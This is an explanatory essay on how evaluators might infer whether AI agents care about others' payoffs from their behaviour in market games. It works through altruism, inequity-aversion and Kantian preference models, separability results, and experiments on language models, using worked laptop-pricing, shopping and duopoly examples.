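# Inferring Whether AI Agents Care About Others from Their Behaviour in Market Games

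## What it means for an AI agent to care about another's payoff

An AI agent is a software system that takes a general instruction, then plans and carries out the steps on its own. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from an enormous quantity of human writing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses agents that take economic actions, such as shopping for a user, bargaining on a user's behalf or setting prices. These actions affect other parties' money, and an agent may or may not give weight to what those parties gain or lose. Economists have long studied the same question in people. A person has other-regarding preferences, or social preferences, if their ranking of outcomes depends on other parties' payoffs as well as their own. Economists can't observe this ranking directly, so they infer it from choices,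 and researchers now do the same with language models.

### A fair price with two explanations

Suppose an agent is selling a refurbished laptop that cost it £60 and is worth £100 to the buyer. The agent charges £80, which leaves each side £20 better off. It may have chosen that price because it cared about the buyer, or because a higher price would have lost the sale.

Economists call this situation a game because what each party gets depends on the other's choice as well as its own. The two sums of £20 are material payoffs, meaning the money or points a party receives, regardless of how anyone feels about the outcome. The observer wants to learn the agent's type, which is the kind of preferences it has. A selfish agent's choices depend only on its own material payoff, while an altruistic agent will give up some of its own to raise another's.

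Suppose a shop next door sells the same laptop for £80. If the agent asks £95, the buyer goes next door and the agent earns nothing, so a selfish agent charges £80. An agent with moderate concern for the buyer also charges £80. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party could do better by changing only its own choice. If there were no shop next door and the agent knew the buyer would pay either £80 or £95, a selfish agent would charge £95, while an agent that dislikes earning far more than the buyer might still charge £80. An observer could then use the price to tell the two agents apart. Economists call this condition identification, meaning that different preferences would produce different observable choices. The condition doesn't hold when the rival shop is present, or in many other competitive markets, and observing more sales at £80 there would not help distinguish the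 agents.

The same ambiguity arises in experiments with people. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, say $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Most proposers offer 40 to 50 percent. Schmidt (2009), in *Social Preferences and Competition*, points out that such an offer may come from a preference for fair divisions or from fear that the responder will reject a worse one. The dictator game removes that fear because the recipient cannot reject the offer. Offers are considerably less generous in this game, and a significant fraction of dictators give nothing, but most still give something. So fear of rejection explains only part of the fairness in the ultimatum game.

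### Two formulas for concern

The simplest description of a caring agent uses one number, the weight on others, written λ:

utility = own payoff + λ × other's payoff

Utility here means only the score by which the agent ranks outcomes. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at λ = 1 it counts the other's pound as equal to its own. With λ = 0.5, the £80 price scores 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 and the £95 price scores 35 + 0.5 × 5 = 37.5, so the agent charges £95. It charges the higher price despite its concern for the buyer because a price only moves money from one side to the other, and an agent with any λ below 1 prefers to keep the pound. Its concern would affect other choices. If, after agreeing the sale price, the agent could spend £5 on a new battery worth £20 to the buyer, it would do so, because half of £20 is more than £5.

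Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion puts a dislike of payoff gaps in place of a weight on the other's payoff. For two parties it reads:

utility = own payoff − α × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

The α term applies when the agent is behind and the β term when it is ahead. With more parties, the model averages the gaps over all the others. A selfish agent has α = β = 0. With β = 0.6, the £95 price scores 35 − 0.6 × 30 = 17, less than the 20 for the even outcome, so this agent charges £80. Any β above 0.5 gives the same choice. The α term can make an agent refuse a profit. At £65 the seller gains £5 and the buyer £35, and with α = 0.2 the sale scores 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −1, worse than no sale.

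The two formulas can lead to different choices in the same situation. The agent with λ = 0.5 charges the high price and replaces the battery. The inequity-averse agent charges the fair price and leaves the old battery in, since replacing it would cost £5 and put the buyer ahead. Both agents care about the buyer's payoff in some sense, but an evaluator (whoever is testing the agent) who looked only at prices would call the first one selfish.

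Neither formula accounts for intentions. Schmidt describes a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer can choose between only two divisions. Keeping eight dollars of ten looks greedy if the alternative was an even split, but generous if the alternative was keeping all ten. Responders reject the eight-two division more often when an even split was available. A model that ranks outcomes by payoffs alone cannot reproduce this difference, because the eight-two division pays the same in both cases.

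### Fair conduct without concern for the buyer

An agent can also treat a buyer well on principle. An agent with a Kantian moral preference judges an act by what would follow if everyone in the same position did it, regardless of how it affects the particular other party. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) formalises this with a degree of morality between 0 and 1. The agent's utility is the payoff it would expect for itself if each of the others switched to the agent's strategy with that probability. An agent with degree 0 is selfish, while one with degree 1 picks the strategy that would serve it best if everybody used it.

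Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, looked for this motive in a laboratory choice that resembles selling a defective good. The seller gains and the buyer loses. Subjects took the selfish option more often when the wording described a sale than when it was neutral. They took it less often when the instructions reminded them that they had an equal chance of landing in either role. The payoffs were identical with and without the reminder, so a dislike of gaps alone does not predict the difference, and a Kantian concern does. (A reminder could also just make the buyer's loss more vivid.)

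In practice, Kantian and altruistic agents are hard to tell apart. Suppose selling a defective laptop gains the seller £10 and costs the buyer £20. An altruistic agent with λ above 0.5 refuses to sell. So does a fully Kantian agent, because it would lose on average if everyone sold such laptops and it were as often buyer as seller. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) notes that Kantian play and play aimed at the other's benefit are observationally equivalent in social dilemmas, games where individual gain conflicts with the common good, even though each Kantian player maximises her own payoff. The two kinds of agent behave differently when a single act does no harm but the general practice would. Suppose a river can absorb the waste from 400 purchases of a cheap detergent, and only 100 of 1,000 shoppers buy it. One more purchase hurts nobody, so an altruistic agent buys. A fully Kantian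 agent declines, because the river could not absorb the waste if all 1,000 bought.

A selfish agent may also help another for later gain. It will charge £80 today instead of £95 if the buyer's return visits are worth more than the £15 it gives up. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) lists such instrumental reciprocity among the explanations of cooperation, alongside concern for the other player and an inaccurate model of the opponent. For example, the selling agent might wrongly believe that the buyer will refuse £95. Mistakes can also hide concern, since the paper notes that apparent selfishness may come from limited planning. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe removed the later gains by making every choice anonymous and one-shot, but an agent's beliefs about the other side can still affect its choices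 in any game where the other side can respond.

### What "preference" claims about a language model

A model can care about another's payoff in this sense without feeling anything. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models by making them choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. They treat a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and say that this lets them avoid questions about consciousness and pleasure. Similarly, to say that an agent has λ = 0.5 is to predict that it will give up some of its own payoff for another party when that party gains more than twice what the agent loses, and not otherwise.

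Such a prediction can fail. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play several short games and fitted a formula containing α, β and a Kantian term to its choices. They obtained β = 0.61 and α = 0.04 for GPT-4o, compared with β = 0.24 and α = 0.16 for human subjects. Both pairs break Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β, which is a reason not to impose it when testing a model. Taken at face value, GPT-4o's β predicts that it would charge £80 for the laptop, while the human β predicts £95. But GPT-4o's choices barely responded to the payoffs. As first mover in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting although both gain from cooperation, it cooperated about 97 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people, and its rate hardly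 changed with the stakes. An agent that weighed the other's payoff would stop helping once helping reduced its own payoff enough. Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o follows a fixed rule of cooperating when possible, and they call their estimates a compact summary without direct psychological meaning. Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same game, so GPT-4o's estimates do not describe language models in general.

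The better test is whether the description predicts choices in games that were not used to fit it. Abels and colleagues ran language models through three social dilemmas and 15 standard tasks that measure preferences. A model of preferences and decision errors fitted in one dilemma had some predictive value in the others, but preferences measured with the standard tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the dilemmas. A value of λ measured once, in a simple task, may therefore not predict behaviour in a market.

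### Whose payoff is the agent's own

So far, the seller's £20 has counted as the agent's own payoff, which is the first term in both formulas. But a language model has no bank account to receive the money.

Many experiments simply define what counts as the agent's own payoff. A prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model $20 in a game with three other players and describes whatever it does not contribute as "the amount you keep for yourself". The agent's own payoff is then the points credited to it, and the result describes how the model plays a role in which it has money to lose.

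In a real market, an agent usually trades with its user's money. If it charges £80 for something that would have sold for £95, the user is £15 worse off, the buyer is £15 better off, and the agent has given up nothing. Altruism means sacrificing something of one's own, so the agent's generosity is not clearly altruistic. The weight λ can still measure how much the agent values the buyer's pound relative to the user's, but a high λ may mean that the agent is serving its user badly, or that the user wants to be generous. Hadfield and Koh compare the user to someone writing a contract, who cannot spell out every preference in advance. The agent has to fill the gaps, and when it fills one badly, the mistake can look like kindness. Hard bargaining is just as ambiguous. People often do well to delegate bargaining to someone less desperate for a deal than they are, so an agent that rejects a reasonable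 offer may be doing what its user wants.

The developer's aims also affect an agent's behaviour, because training shapes the model before any user gives it a task. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents in an online shopping task faced competing objectives from the parties they served. Stronger adherence to prior alignment, the behaviour instilled by training, could override the immediate user's preference. A selling agent might charge £80 because its training favoured accommodating answers, without giving any weight to the £15 on either side.

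An evaluator has to define the agent's "own" payoff before interpreting any choice, because the inference depends on that definition. If own payoff is the user's money, choosing a price of £80 over £95 implies a λ of at least 1, or a β of at least 0.5. If own payoff is points that the agent receives regardless of the price, the same choice doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, so any positive weight on the buyer's payoff is enough to explain it.

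### How generous people think an agent should be

What a user would want is partly an empirical question. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people how a language model ought to behave when it divides money on someone's behalf. In September 2025, 1,153 people from a representative UK sample rated the social appropriateness of the eleven whole-pound divisions of £10 in a dictator game, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half read about a human dictator, and half about a model to which a human had delegated the task. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating, so their answers reflect shared norms more than private taste.

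Both groups rated the even split most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the eleven divisions, from giving nothing to giving £7, lower when the model made them. The difference was largest at £4, about 0.21 points, and was not reliable from £8 upwards. Participants rated the even split itself about 0.20 points lower. Since that split was still the norm, part of the drop is probably an objection to a model making the decision at all, rather than a wish for more generosity.

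In October 2025, 1,505 people from a representative US sample rated how appropriate it is to reject offers in an ultimatum game over $10. Overall, their ratings did not differ reliably between rejections by a person and rejections by a model acting for that person. Rejecting a low offer was not reliably more acceptable when a model had made the offer, but rejecting an offer of $6 or more was, by 0.12 points at $6 and 0.17 at $10. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this as disapproval of a model that is too generous at the expense of the person it works for.

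The two experiments differed in who they said would get the dictator's money. The UK answer sheet listed what "the LLM" gets, so a participant could picture the money staying with a machine that has no use for it, and nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when the dictator was a model. The US answer sheet credited the money to the human behind the model, and participants there approved less of generous offers. The games, countries and questions also differed, so the comparison is not clean, but it fits the idea that people judge a generous agent by whose money they think it is giving away.

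## Why competitive markets hide concern for others

When the shop next door sells the same laptop for £80, a selfish seller and a moderately altruistic one both charge £80. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) proves more generally that altruistic, envious and inequity-averse agents can all buy and sell exactly as selfish agents would, and identifies the condition on preferences under which they do. The result applies to price-takers, traders who are too small to move the market price and choose only how much to buy or sell at it. Other results cover auctions where traders name their own prices and markets where several sellers compete for one buyer. Concern stays hidden for different reasons in these markets, and in some of them a strong enough concern can still show in behaviour.

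### Two agents with the same shopping basket

Suppose an agent has £12 to spend on rice at £1 a kilo and oil at £2 a litre. It values x kilos of rice and y litres of oil at m = √(xy), so it wants some of each. A selfish agent buys the affordable basket with the highest m, which is six kilos and three litres. This basket gives m = √18, or about 4.24. Spending the £12 on eight kilos and two litres, or on four kilos and four litres, gives only 4.

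Now take an altruistic agent with the same tastes, which ranks outcomes by

ln(m own) + 0.5 × ln(m other)

Here "m other" is the value that another person gets from their own basket, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra unit of m count for less than the one before. Suppose the other person has £2 and buys one kilo and half a litre, so m other is about 0.71. If the altruistic agent buys six kilos and three litres, it scores 1.45 − 0.17, or about 1.27. If it buys eight kilos and two litres, it scores 1.39 − 0.17, or about 1.21. So it buys six and three too. If the other person had £20, the second term would be 0.98 instead of −0.17, which would raise both scores by the same amount, and six and three would still score 0.06 higher.

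The altruistic agent cares about the other person in the sense that its score rises and falls with their basket. This concern doesn't affect its shopping because nothing it buys for itself changes what the other person gets. The same holds for an agent with a weight of −0.5, which prefers the other person to have less, so purchases don't reveal spite either.

### The separability theorem

Dufwenberg and colleagues call preferences separable if the agent's ranking of its own bundles of goods does not change with what others have. An agent with separable preferences has a utility of the form

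utility = V(m(own bundle), others' bundles, everyone's budgets)

The function m scores the agent's own bundle without reference to anyone else. The function V combines that score with whatever the agent cares about in other people's situations, and increases with m.

The budgets appear in the formula because an agent may care about what others could have bought as well as what they did buy. In a 2009 version of the paper, Dufwenberg and colleagues give the example of Adam, who is allergic to apples, and Eve, who spends her money on them. Adam doesn't want Eve's apples, but he may envy her budget, which would have bought him more pears. Similarly, a childless person may want every family to be able to afford childcare, whether or not the family uses it.

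Many familiar preferences fit this form. One is a weight λ on the other's payoff, if each party's payoff is the m of its own bundle. Another is Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, with gaps in m replacing gaps in money. Bolton and Ockenfels's model, in which people dislike being far from the average payoff, also fits, as does Charness and Rabin's, in which people care about the worst-off party and the total payoff.

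An agent's demand is the bundle it buys at each combination of prices and income. The theorem is that a price-taker's demand is independent of what others have if and only if its preferences are separable. The "if" and "only if" parts have separate proofs.

When an agent's preferences are separable, V rises with m, so the best affordable bundle is always the one with the highest m, whatever other people have. Heidhues and Riedel's *Do Social Preferences Matter in Competitive Markets?* explains the same point through the rate at which an agent would swap one good for another. At six kilos of rice and three litres of oil, the shopper would exchange a little rice for oil at half a litre per kilo. The market rate is the same, since a litre of oil costs twice as much as a kilo of rice, so the shopper has no reason to change its basket. Adding concern for others multiplies the value of extra rice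 and the value of extra oil by the same factor. The swap rate is the ratio of these two values, so the factor cancels and the rate stays at half a litre per kilo.

Conversely, suppose an agent's purchases never vary with what others have, and an observer knows what it would buy at every combination of prices and income. If these purchases use up the budget, change smoothly and come from maximising some utility, then by a theorem of Hurwicz and Uzawa, maximising some function m of the agent's own bundle produces all of them. Because the purchases don't depend on what others have, the same m must rank the agent's own bundles in every social situation. Two bundles with equal m are therefore always equally good for the agent overall, so its total utility depends on its own bundle only through m, as the formula with V requires.

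The complete record of the rice and oil shopper's purchases shows that it always spends half its income on each good. From this the observer can recover √(xy), or another formula that ranks baskets in the same order, but not the weight of 0.5 on the other person's basket, because the record would be identical if that weight were 0 or −0.5. As with the laptop sales at £80, more observations would not help. If the shopper is an AI agent that buys the best basket for its user at posted prices, its purchases are evidence that it shops competently, but not that it is selfish.

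The theorem also implies that if an agent buys more rice only because its neighbour has more, its preferences aren't separable. Its purchases then reveal an interest in others, though not necessarily a kind one, since the agent may just want to keep up with its neighbour.

### Why utility has to rise with the agent's own consumption

An agent that cares about others might prefer to have less, even if nobody else gains from its loss. The theorem excludes such agents. Consider an inequity-averse agent with β = 1.2 and £12, facing someone with £2, and let money stand for m. It scores 12 − 1.2 × 10 = 0. Throwing away £1 raises its score to 11 − 1.2 × 9 = 0.2, so it would rather throw the pound away than spend it. A selfish agent would never do this, so an observer could tell the two apart by the unspent money.

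Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that β is below 1 because they find it very implausible that people would throw money away to reduce their lead over others. With β = 0.6, the agent scores 6 if it keeps the £12 and 5.6 if it throws £1 away, so it spends everything and the theorem applies. The requirement still allows generosity, since an altruist can prefer that someone else had its last pound, as long as it would rather spend that pound than throw it away.

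Heidhues and Riedel show that the converse needs a similar assumption. Their example is an agent that wants exactly one unit of each of two goods. What others consume might affect how this agent ranks larger bundles, but this would never affect its purchases because it never buys larger bundles. Its demand would be independent of what others consume even though its preferences were not separable.

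### The same prices with or without altruists

If altruists buy what selfish agents would buy, their presence doesn't change market prices. Suppose a thousand traders each bring 5 kilos of rice and 3.5 litres of oil to a market, and another thousand each bring 2 kilos of rice. At £1 a kilo and £2 a litre, each richer trader has goods worth £12 and each poorer trader has goods worth £2. If everyone has the tastes of the earlier shopper, each richer trader wants 6 kilos and 3 litres, and each poorer trader wants 1 kilo and half a litre. Together they want 7,000 kilos and 3,500 litres, which is what they brought, so these prices are an equilibrium. Replacing 400 of the richer traders with altruists who have the same tastes changes neither what each trader buys nor the prices.

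Dufwenberg and colleagues prove this for economies in general. They pair each economy with an "internal" one, which Heidhues and Riedel call the ego-economy. Each person in it keeps the same goods, m and shares in firms but cares only about their own bundle. If everyone's preferences are separable and rise with their own consumption, the two economies have the same set of equilibria. An observer with full records of every price, purchase and production plan could not tell which economy produced them. Dufwenberg and colleagues therefore caution researchers against concluding from classical competitive behaviour that traders are selfish.

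The result assumes that firms maximise profit, but owners who care about others may not want them to. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe a firm with one large shareholder and many small ones who together hold a majority. If the small shareholders envy the large one, they may vote to keep profits down. Their envy would then show in the firm's decisions, though still not in what they buy.

Traders who care about each other might also reject the competitive outcome, since a group of them could withdraw and share their goods in some other way. Dufwenberg and colleagues consider this in an economy without firms, assuming that any group can share out extra goods so that all its members gain. As they add more and more copies of each trader, the only outcomes that no group can improve on for itself are competitive equilibria. But there may be no such outcome. In one example with three agents and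 one good, each agent cares twice as much about the next agent round a circle as about itself. Whoever holds some of the good can gain by joining with the agent they favour and handing it over, so no division is stable. The example depends on agents being willing to give their goods away, which they cannot do by trading at market prices.

### Adding a gift

The two shoppers part ways once they can give money away. Suppose the agent with £12 may hand any part of it to the person with £2 before they both go shopping. The selfish agent gives nothing, since every pound it gives lowers the value of its own basket. To find the altruist's gift, note that the best basket for someone with these tastes and £w is worth w/√8. The altruist therefore chooses the gift g that maximises

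ln(12 − g) + 0.5 × ln(2 + g)

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice. At the best gift, one more pound adds as much to the score in either person's hands:

1/(12 − g) = 0.5/(2 + g)

This gives g = 8/3, or about £2.67. The altruist has £9.33 left and buys 4.67 kilos and 2.33 litres. A selfish agent with £9.33 would buy the same amounts, so only the gift shows the altruist's concern.

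The agent's weight per pound, λ, differs from the 0.5 in this formula because the 0.5 multiplies a logarithm. Before the gift, an extra pound for the poorer person adds three times as much to the altruist's score as an extra pound for the altruist, so λ is 3. The altruist gives until λ falls to 1. If the other person started with £6, λ would start at 1 and the altruist would give nothing. An evaluator who paired this agent with a recipient who had £8 would see no gift and might wrongly classify the agent as selfish.

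An agent that cares about others may also refuse to give because its gift alone would do too little good to make up for its own loss. In an example adapted from Dufwenberg and colleagues, two rich agents hold one unit of a good each and a poor agent holds none. Each rich agent values a unit held by the poor agent at two-thirds of a unit of its own, and is indifferent to the other rich agent. Neither gives anything on its own, because it would lose 1 and gain only two-thirds. If both gave their whole unit, the poor agent would have two, and each rich agent would score 4/3 instead of 1. Both would therefore accept a binding rule that made them give together. Schmidt makes this argument for redistributive taxation. An evaluator could test for such concern by offering agents a joint gift that takes effect only if all of them agree.

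### Equal trades with unequal welfare

If the richer agent is an altruist, the market outcome is inefficient, meaning that some change could help someone without hurting anyone. The gift is such a change, since it raises the altruist's score from 1.27 to 1.44 and the value of the poorer person's basket from 0.71 to 1.65. If the richer agent is selfish, the same trades lead to an efficient outcome, because the gift would make that agent worse off.

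According to the first welfare theorem, competitive equilibria are efficient. Dufwenberg and colleagues find that this generally fails when agents care about others, even if every price and purchase is the same as in an economy of selfish agents. If extra goods can always be shared so that everyone gains, a government can still reach any efficient outcome by redistributing income first and then letting people trade. Such redistribution would bring about the £2.67 transfer that the market for rice and oil cannot make.

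Dufwenberg and colleagues describe an extreme case of spite, a "hateful society" of two agents in which each agent's score is the value of its own bundle minus twice the value of the other's. At market prices, each consumes as much as it can, just as a selfish agent would. But if they hold equal amounts of the goods, both scores are negative, and both would rise if all the goods vanished. Their trades would not reveal this, so an observer who took those trades as proof of ordinary self-interest would be badly wrong about which outcomes the agents prefer.

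An evaluator therefore cannot tell from market conduct how an agent would act if it gained powers that the market doesn't give it. Two agents with identical trading records may differ in whether they would make a gift, support a tax or destroy another party's goods.

### Traders who name their own prices

Unlike price-takers, many traders influence the price. Joel Sobel, who co-authored the separability theorem, proved a similar result for a double auction, a market in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask.

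In Sobel's version, each seller has one unit and a cost of supplying it, and each buyer wants at most one unit and has a value for it. All traders submit their bids and asks simultaneously. These determine a price, and the buyers who bid more than the price trade with the sellers who asked less. If every trader cares only about its own gain, the equilibrium is competitive, meaning that buyers want as many units at the resulting price as sellers are willing to supply. Sobel found that the same outcome follows if traders also care about everyone else's gains, or about how fairly others bid. In place of separability, he assumed that a buyer whose value is above the price would rather trade at that price than let someone else do so.

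The assumption matters because it makes buyers compete. If the price is too low, more buyers want a unit than can have one. A buyer who misses out can bid slightly more and take a unit from another buyer. As long as such buyers want to do this, the low price cannot last.

A sufficiently altruistic buyer would not want to take a unit from a rival that values it more. Suppose one unit is for sale at a price of 5, and a buyer that values it at 6 could take it from a rival that values it at 9. If the buyer takes the unit, it gains 1 and the rival gains nothing. If it leaves the unit to the rival, the rival gains 4, which is worth 2 to a buyer with λ = 0.5. That buyer would leave the unit, so the replacement assumption fails. The assumption holds for mild altruists, because a buyer with λ below 0.25 would take the unit.

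An inequity-averse buyer has even more reason to trade than a selfish one. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, and comparing itself only with the rival, it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it buys and −4 if the rival earns 4 instead, so it competes for the unit to avoid falling behind.

The difference can affect the price. Suppose the seller's cost is 3, the seller asks 5, and the rival bids 5. A selfish buyer with a value of 6 would bid 5.50 and take the unit, so the price could not stay at 5. That buyer would have a reason to outbid the rival at any price below 6. The buyer with λ = 0.5 stays out, and the rival can keep paying 5. A price below the competitive level could therefore indicate strong concern, although a buyer that had agreed with the rival to keep prices down would also stay out. In most double auctions with people, beginning with Vernon Smith's in 1962, prices have moved close to the competitive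 level.

### Sellers who compete for one buyer

Fehr and Schmidt studied a market simple enough to analyse completely. Several proposers each offer a share of a pie to a single responder. For example, the proposers could be sellers offering the same laptop to one buyer, where a lower price gives the buyer a larger share of the gains from trade. The responder can accept or reject the highest offer. If it accepts, the winning proposer keeps the rest of the pie and the losing proposers get nothing. If it rejects, nobody gets anything. A random draw settles ties for the highest offer.

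Selfish proposers outbid each other until at least two of them offer the whole pie. Fehr and Schmidt prove that inequity-averse proposers reach the same outcome, whatever their α and β, and whether or not they know one another's preferences. No other outcome is possible in an equilibrium where players make no empty threats.

To see why, take two proposers, one responder and a pie of 1, and suppose both proposers offer 0.60. Each has an even chance of winning. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, and with gaps averaged over the two other players, the winner keeps 0.40 and scores

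0.40 − ½ × 1 × (0.60 − 0.40) − ½ × 0.5 × (0.40 − 0) = 0.20

The loser has nothing, while the others have 0.60 and 0.40, so the loser scores −0.50. The tie gives each proposer the average of the winner's and loser's scores, −0.15. A proposer that raises its offer to 0.61 wins for certain, keeps 0.39 and scores about 0.18, so it does much better by outbidding the other proposer.

| Type of proposer | Both offer 0.60 | Wins with 0.61 |
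|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Altruistic, λ = 0.5 towards each of the others | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Inequity-averse, α = 1 and β = 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.18 |

All three types keep raising their offers until they offer the whole pie. The inequity-averse proposer scores −0.50 whenever it loses, because the other two players then have the whole pie between them. It scores more than that if it wins with any offer of at least half but less than the whole pie, so it always prefers to win. When both proposers offer the whole pie, each scores −0.50, which is worse than the −0.06 they could each have expected if both had offered an even split. They dislike the unequal outcome, but neither can prevent it, because if one insists on a fair offer, the other wins and the responder still gets most of the pie.

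The economist Alvin Roth and three colleagues ran this market in 1991 in the United States, Japan, Israel and Slovenia, with nine proposers and one responder. Fehr and Schmidt report that every session reached the predicted outcome after about five or six of its ten periods, with the responder taking virtually the entire pie.

Roth and his colleagues also ran the ultimatum game, which has a single proposer, in the same countries. About 70 percent of final-period offers gave the responder 40 to 50 percent of the money, and only 3 percent gave less than 20 percent. Responders in the United States and Slovenia rejected offers significantly more often than those in Japan and Israel, which suggests that attitudes to unfair offers differed between countries. But the competitive markets converged on the same division everywhere. Selfish and inequity-averse proposers would both have produced that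 division, so we could not have learned from the market data alone that many people turn down money to avoid an unequal split.

The first few rounds are harder to interpret. In the model, proposers offer the whole pie from the start, but people took several rounds to offer that much. Some may have kept their offers low because they hoped others would too, and some may have needed time to learn that low offers lose. An observer who stopped after two rounds could easily mistake inexperience for restraint. The same applies to an AI agent in its first rounds in an unfamiliar market.

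### Buyers who compete for one seller

Competition among responders also makes fair-minded agents look selfish, but less reliably. In this version, one proposer offers a share to several responders. They all see the offer and decide at the same time whether to accept it. A random draw gives the share to one of those who accept, and the other responders get nothing.

If a responder expects someone else to accept an offer of zero, its own refusal changes nothing, so it may as well accept. Fehr and Schmidt show that an equilibrium therefore exists in which the proposer offers nothing and every responder accepts, provided the proposer's β is not too high. Unlike in the market with competing proposers, this isn't always the only equilibrium. If all the responders would reject a low offer, each can keep the outcome equal by rejecting it too. With n players in total, and responders who all have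 the same α and β, the highest offer they can secure in this way is

α / ((1 − β)(n − 1) + 2α + β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, two responders can secure up to 0.29 of the pie, nine can secure up to 0.14, and a hundred only about 0.02. A single selfish responder reduces this share to zero, because it accepts any offer and the others can no longer prevent an unequal outcome. In this market, concern for fairness can still raise the responders' share if the group is small and every member is willing to refuse.

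Fehr and Schmidt had only one small experiment to compare with this prediction, by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere in 1997. Each responder stated the smallest share of 50 French francs they would accept. By the fifth and last period, 71 percent of responders would accept an offer of zero, and the average minimum was below 5 percent of the total. Proposers offered 15 percent on average, although nobody had told them how little responders would accept. No offer reached 25 percent. Offers had fallen steadily, so Fehr and Schmidt suspect that they would have fallen further with more periods.

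The number of competing responders also changes what a fair-minded proposer does. A proposer facing one responder prefers an even split if its β is above one half. With two responders, it gives money away only if its β is above two-thirds, because a gift to one responder reduces the proposer's average lead by less. Fehr and Schmidt's threshold for n players is (n − 1)/n, which rises towards 1 as more responders join.

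The inequity-averse laptop seller from the earlier example has β = 0.6, between these two thresholds. With one buyer, it charges £80. Suppose there are now two buyers, who each value the laptop at £100 and will accept any price up to that. One of them will go without the laptop whatever the price. At £80 the seller scores 20 − ½ × 0.6 × 20 = 14, since it is level with one buyer and £20 ahead of the other. At £100 it scores 40 − 0.6 × 40 = 16, so it charges £100. The seller's dislike of inequality hasn't changed, but an observer who saw only the sale with two buyers could not distinguish it from a selfish seller.

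## Prices and bids that have more than one explanation

Some markets end up far from the competitive outcome. Prices stay high or fall to cost, or traders who could both gain fail to trade. A firm that leaves sales to its rival, or charges its customers low prices, may be acting out of a concern for others that competition would hide. It may also have selfish reasons for doing so, or may simply be playing badly.

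### Holding back output

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each chooses how much to produce, and every unit sells for 12 minus the total output. If both firms are selfish and play only once, each produces 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, since producing 3 or 5 would earn it 15.

The firms would earn more if both produced less. A monopolist that owned both would produce 6 in total, with 3 from each firm. The price would be 6, and each firm would earn 18. But a selfish firm that expects its rival to produce 3 does best by producing 4.5. It then earns 20.25, and the rival's profit falls to 13.5.

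A firm that cares about its rival is less willing to do this, because each extra unit lowers the price the rival gets. With weight λ on the rival's profit, a firm that produces q while its rival produces r maximises

q(12 − q − r) + λr(12 − q − r)

At the best output, a little more production neither raises nor lowers this score, so 12 − 2q − r − λr = 0. If both firms have the same λ, each produces

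q = 12/(3 + λ)

This gives 4 each at λ = 0 and 3 each at λ = 1. Two firms that care about each other as much as themselves therefore charge their customers the monopoly price.

Two selfish firms can sustain the same output if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each produces 3 as long as the other does, and both return to 4 for good if either produces more. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 2.25 at once and loses 2 in every later round. Its discount factor δ is the value it places today on a pound in the next round, which may be below 1 because the firm is impatient or because the game might end. The later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so the firm keeps producing 3 if

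2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.25

This holds when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

A fully Kantian firm also produces 3, because that output would earn it the most if both firms chose it. For a degree of morality k between 0 and 1, each Kantian firm produces 12/(3 + k), the same amount as an altruistic firm with λ = k. Two inequity-averse firms can also stay at 3 if their β is at least 0.5, because a firm that produced more would dislike earning more than the other.

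### Selling at cost

A firm might instead care about its customers. Consumers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. In this market it equals half the square of total output. A firm that gives it weight μ, and gives no weight to its rival, maximises

q(12 − q − r) + μ(q + r)²/2

If both firms have the same μ, each produces

q = 12/(3 − 2μ)

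At μ = 0.25 each firm produces 4.8 and the price is 2.40. At μ = 0.5 each produces 6 and the price is zero, which is the cost of production. A weight of one half is enough to bring the price down to cost because each firm makes only half of the units sold. An extra unit lowers the price of all of them, so consumers gain twice what the firm loses on its existing sales. At μ = 0.5 the firm counts half of the consumers' gain, which offsets its own loss, so it keeps expanding until the price reaches zero.

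Selfish firms also end up selling at cost if they compete by setting prices and every buyer goes to the cheaper firm, just as competing proposers end up offering the whole pie. Spite also leads firms to sell at cost. A firm with λ = −1, which cares only about how far its profit exceeds its rival's, produces 12/2 = 6.

Concern for rivals and concern for customers can also cancel out. If firms put weight λ on rivals and μ on customers, each firm produces 12/(3 + λ − 2μ). When λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, each firm produces 4, the same as a selfish firm.

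### Observations that separate the explanations

An evaluator can tell these firms apart by changing one thing at a time. For example, the firm being tested could face a programmed rival that keeps to its usual output and returns to 4 only if the firm breaks an arrangement with it.

The evaluator could announce which round is the last. In that round, a selfish firm that had produced 3 for fear of retaliation produces 4.5, because no one can retaliate afterwards, while a firm with λ = 1 still produces 3.

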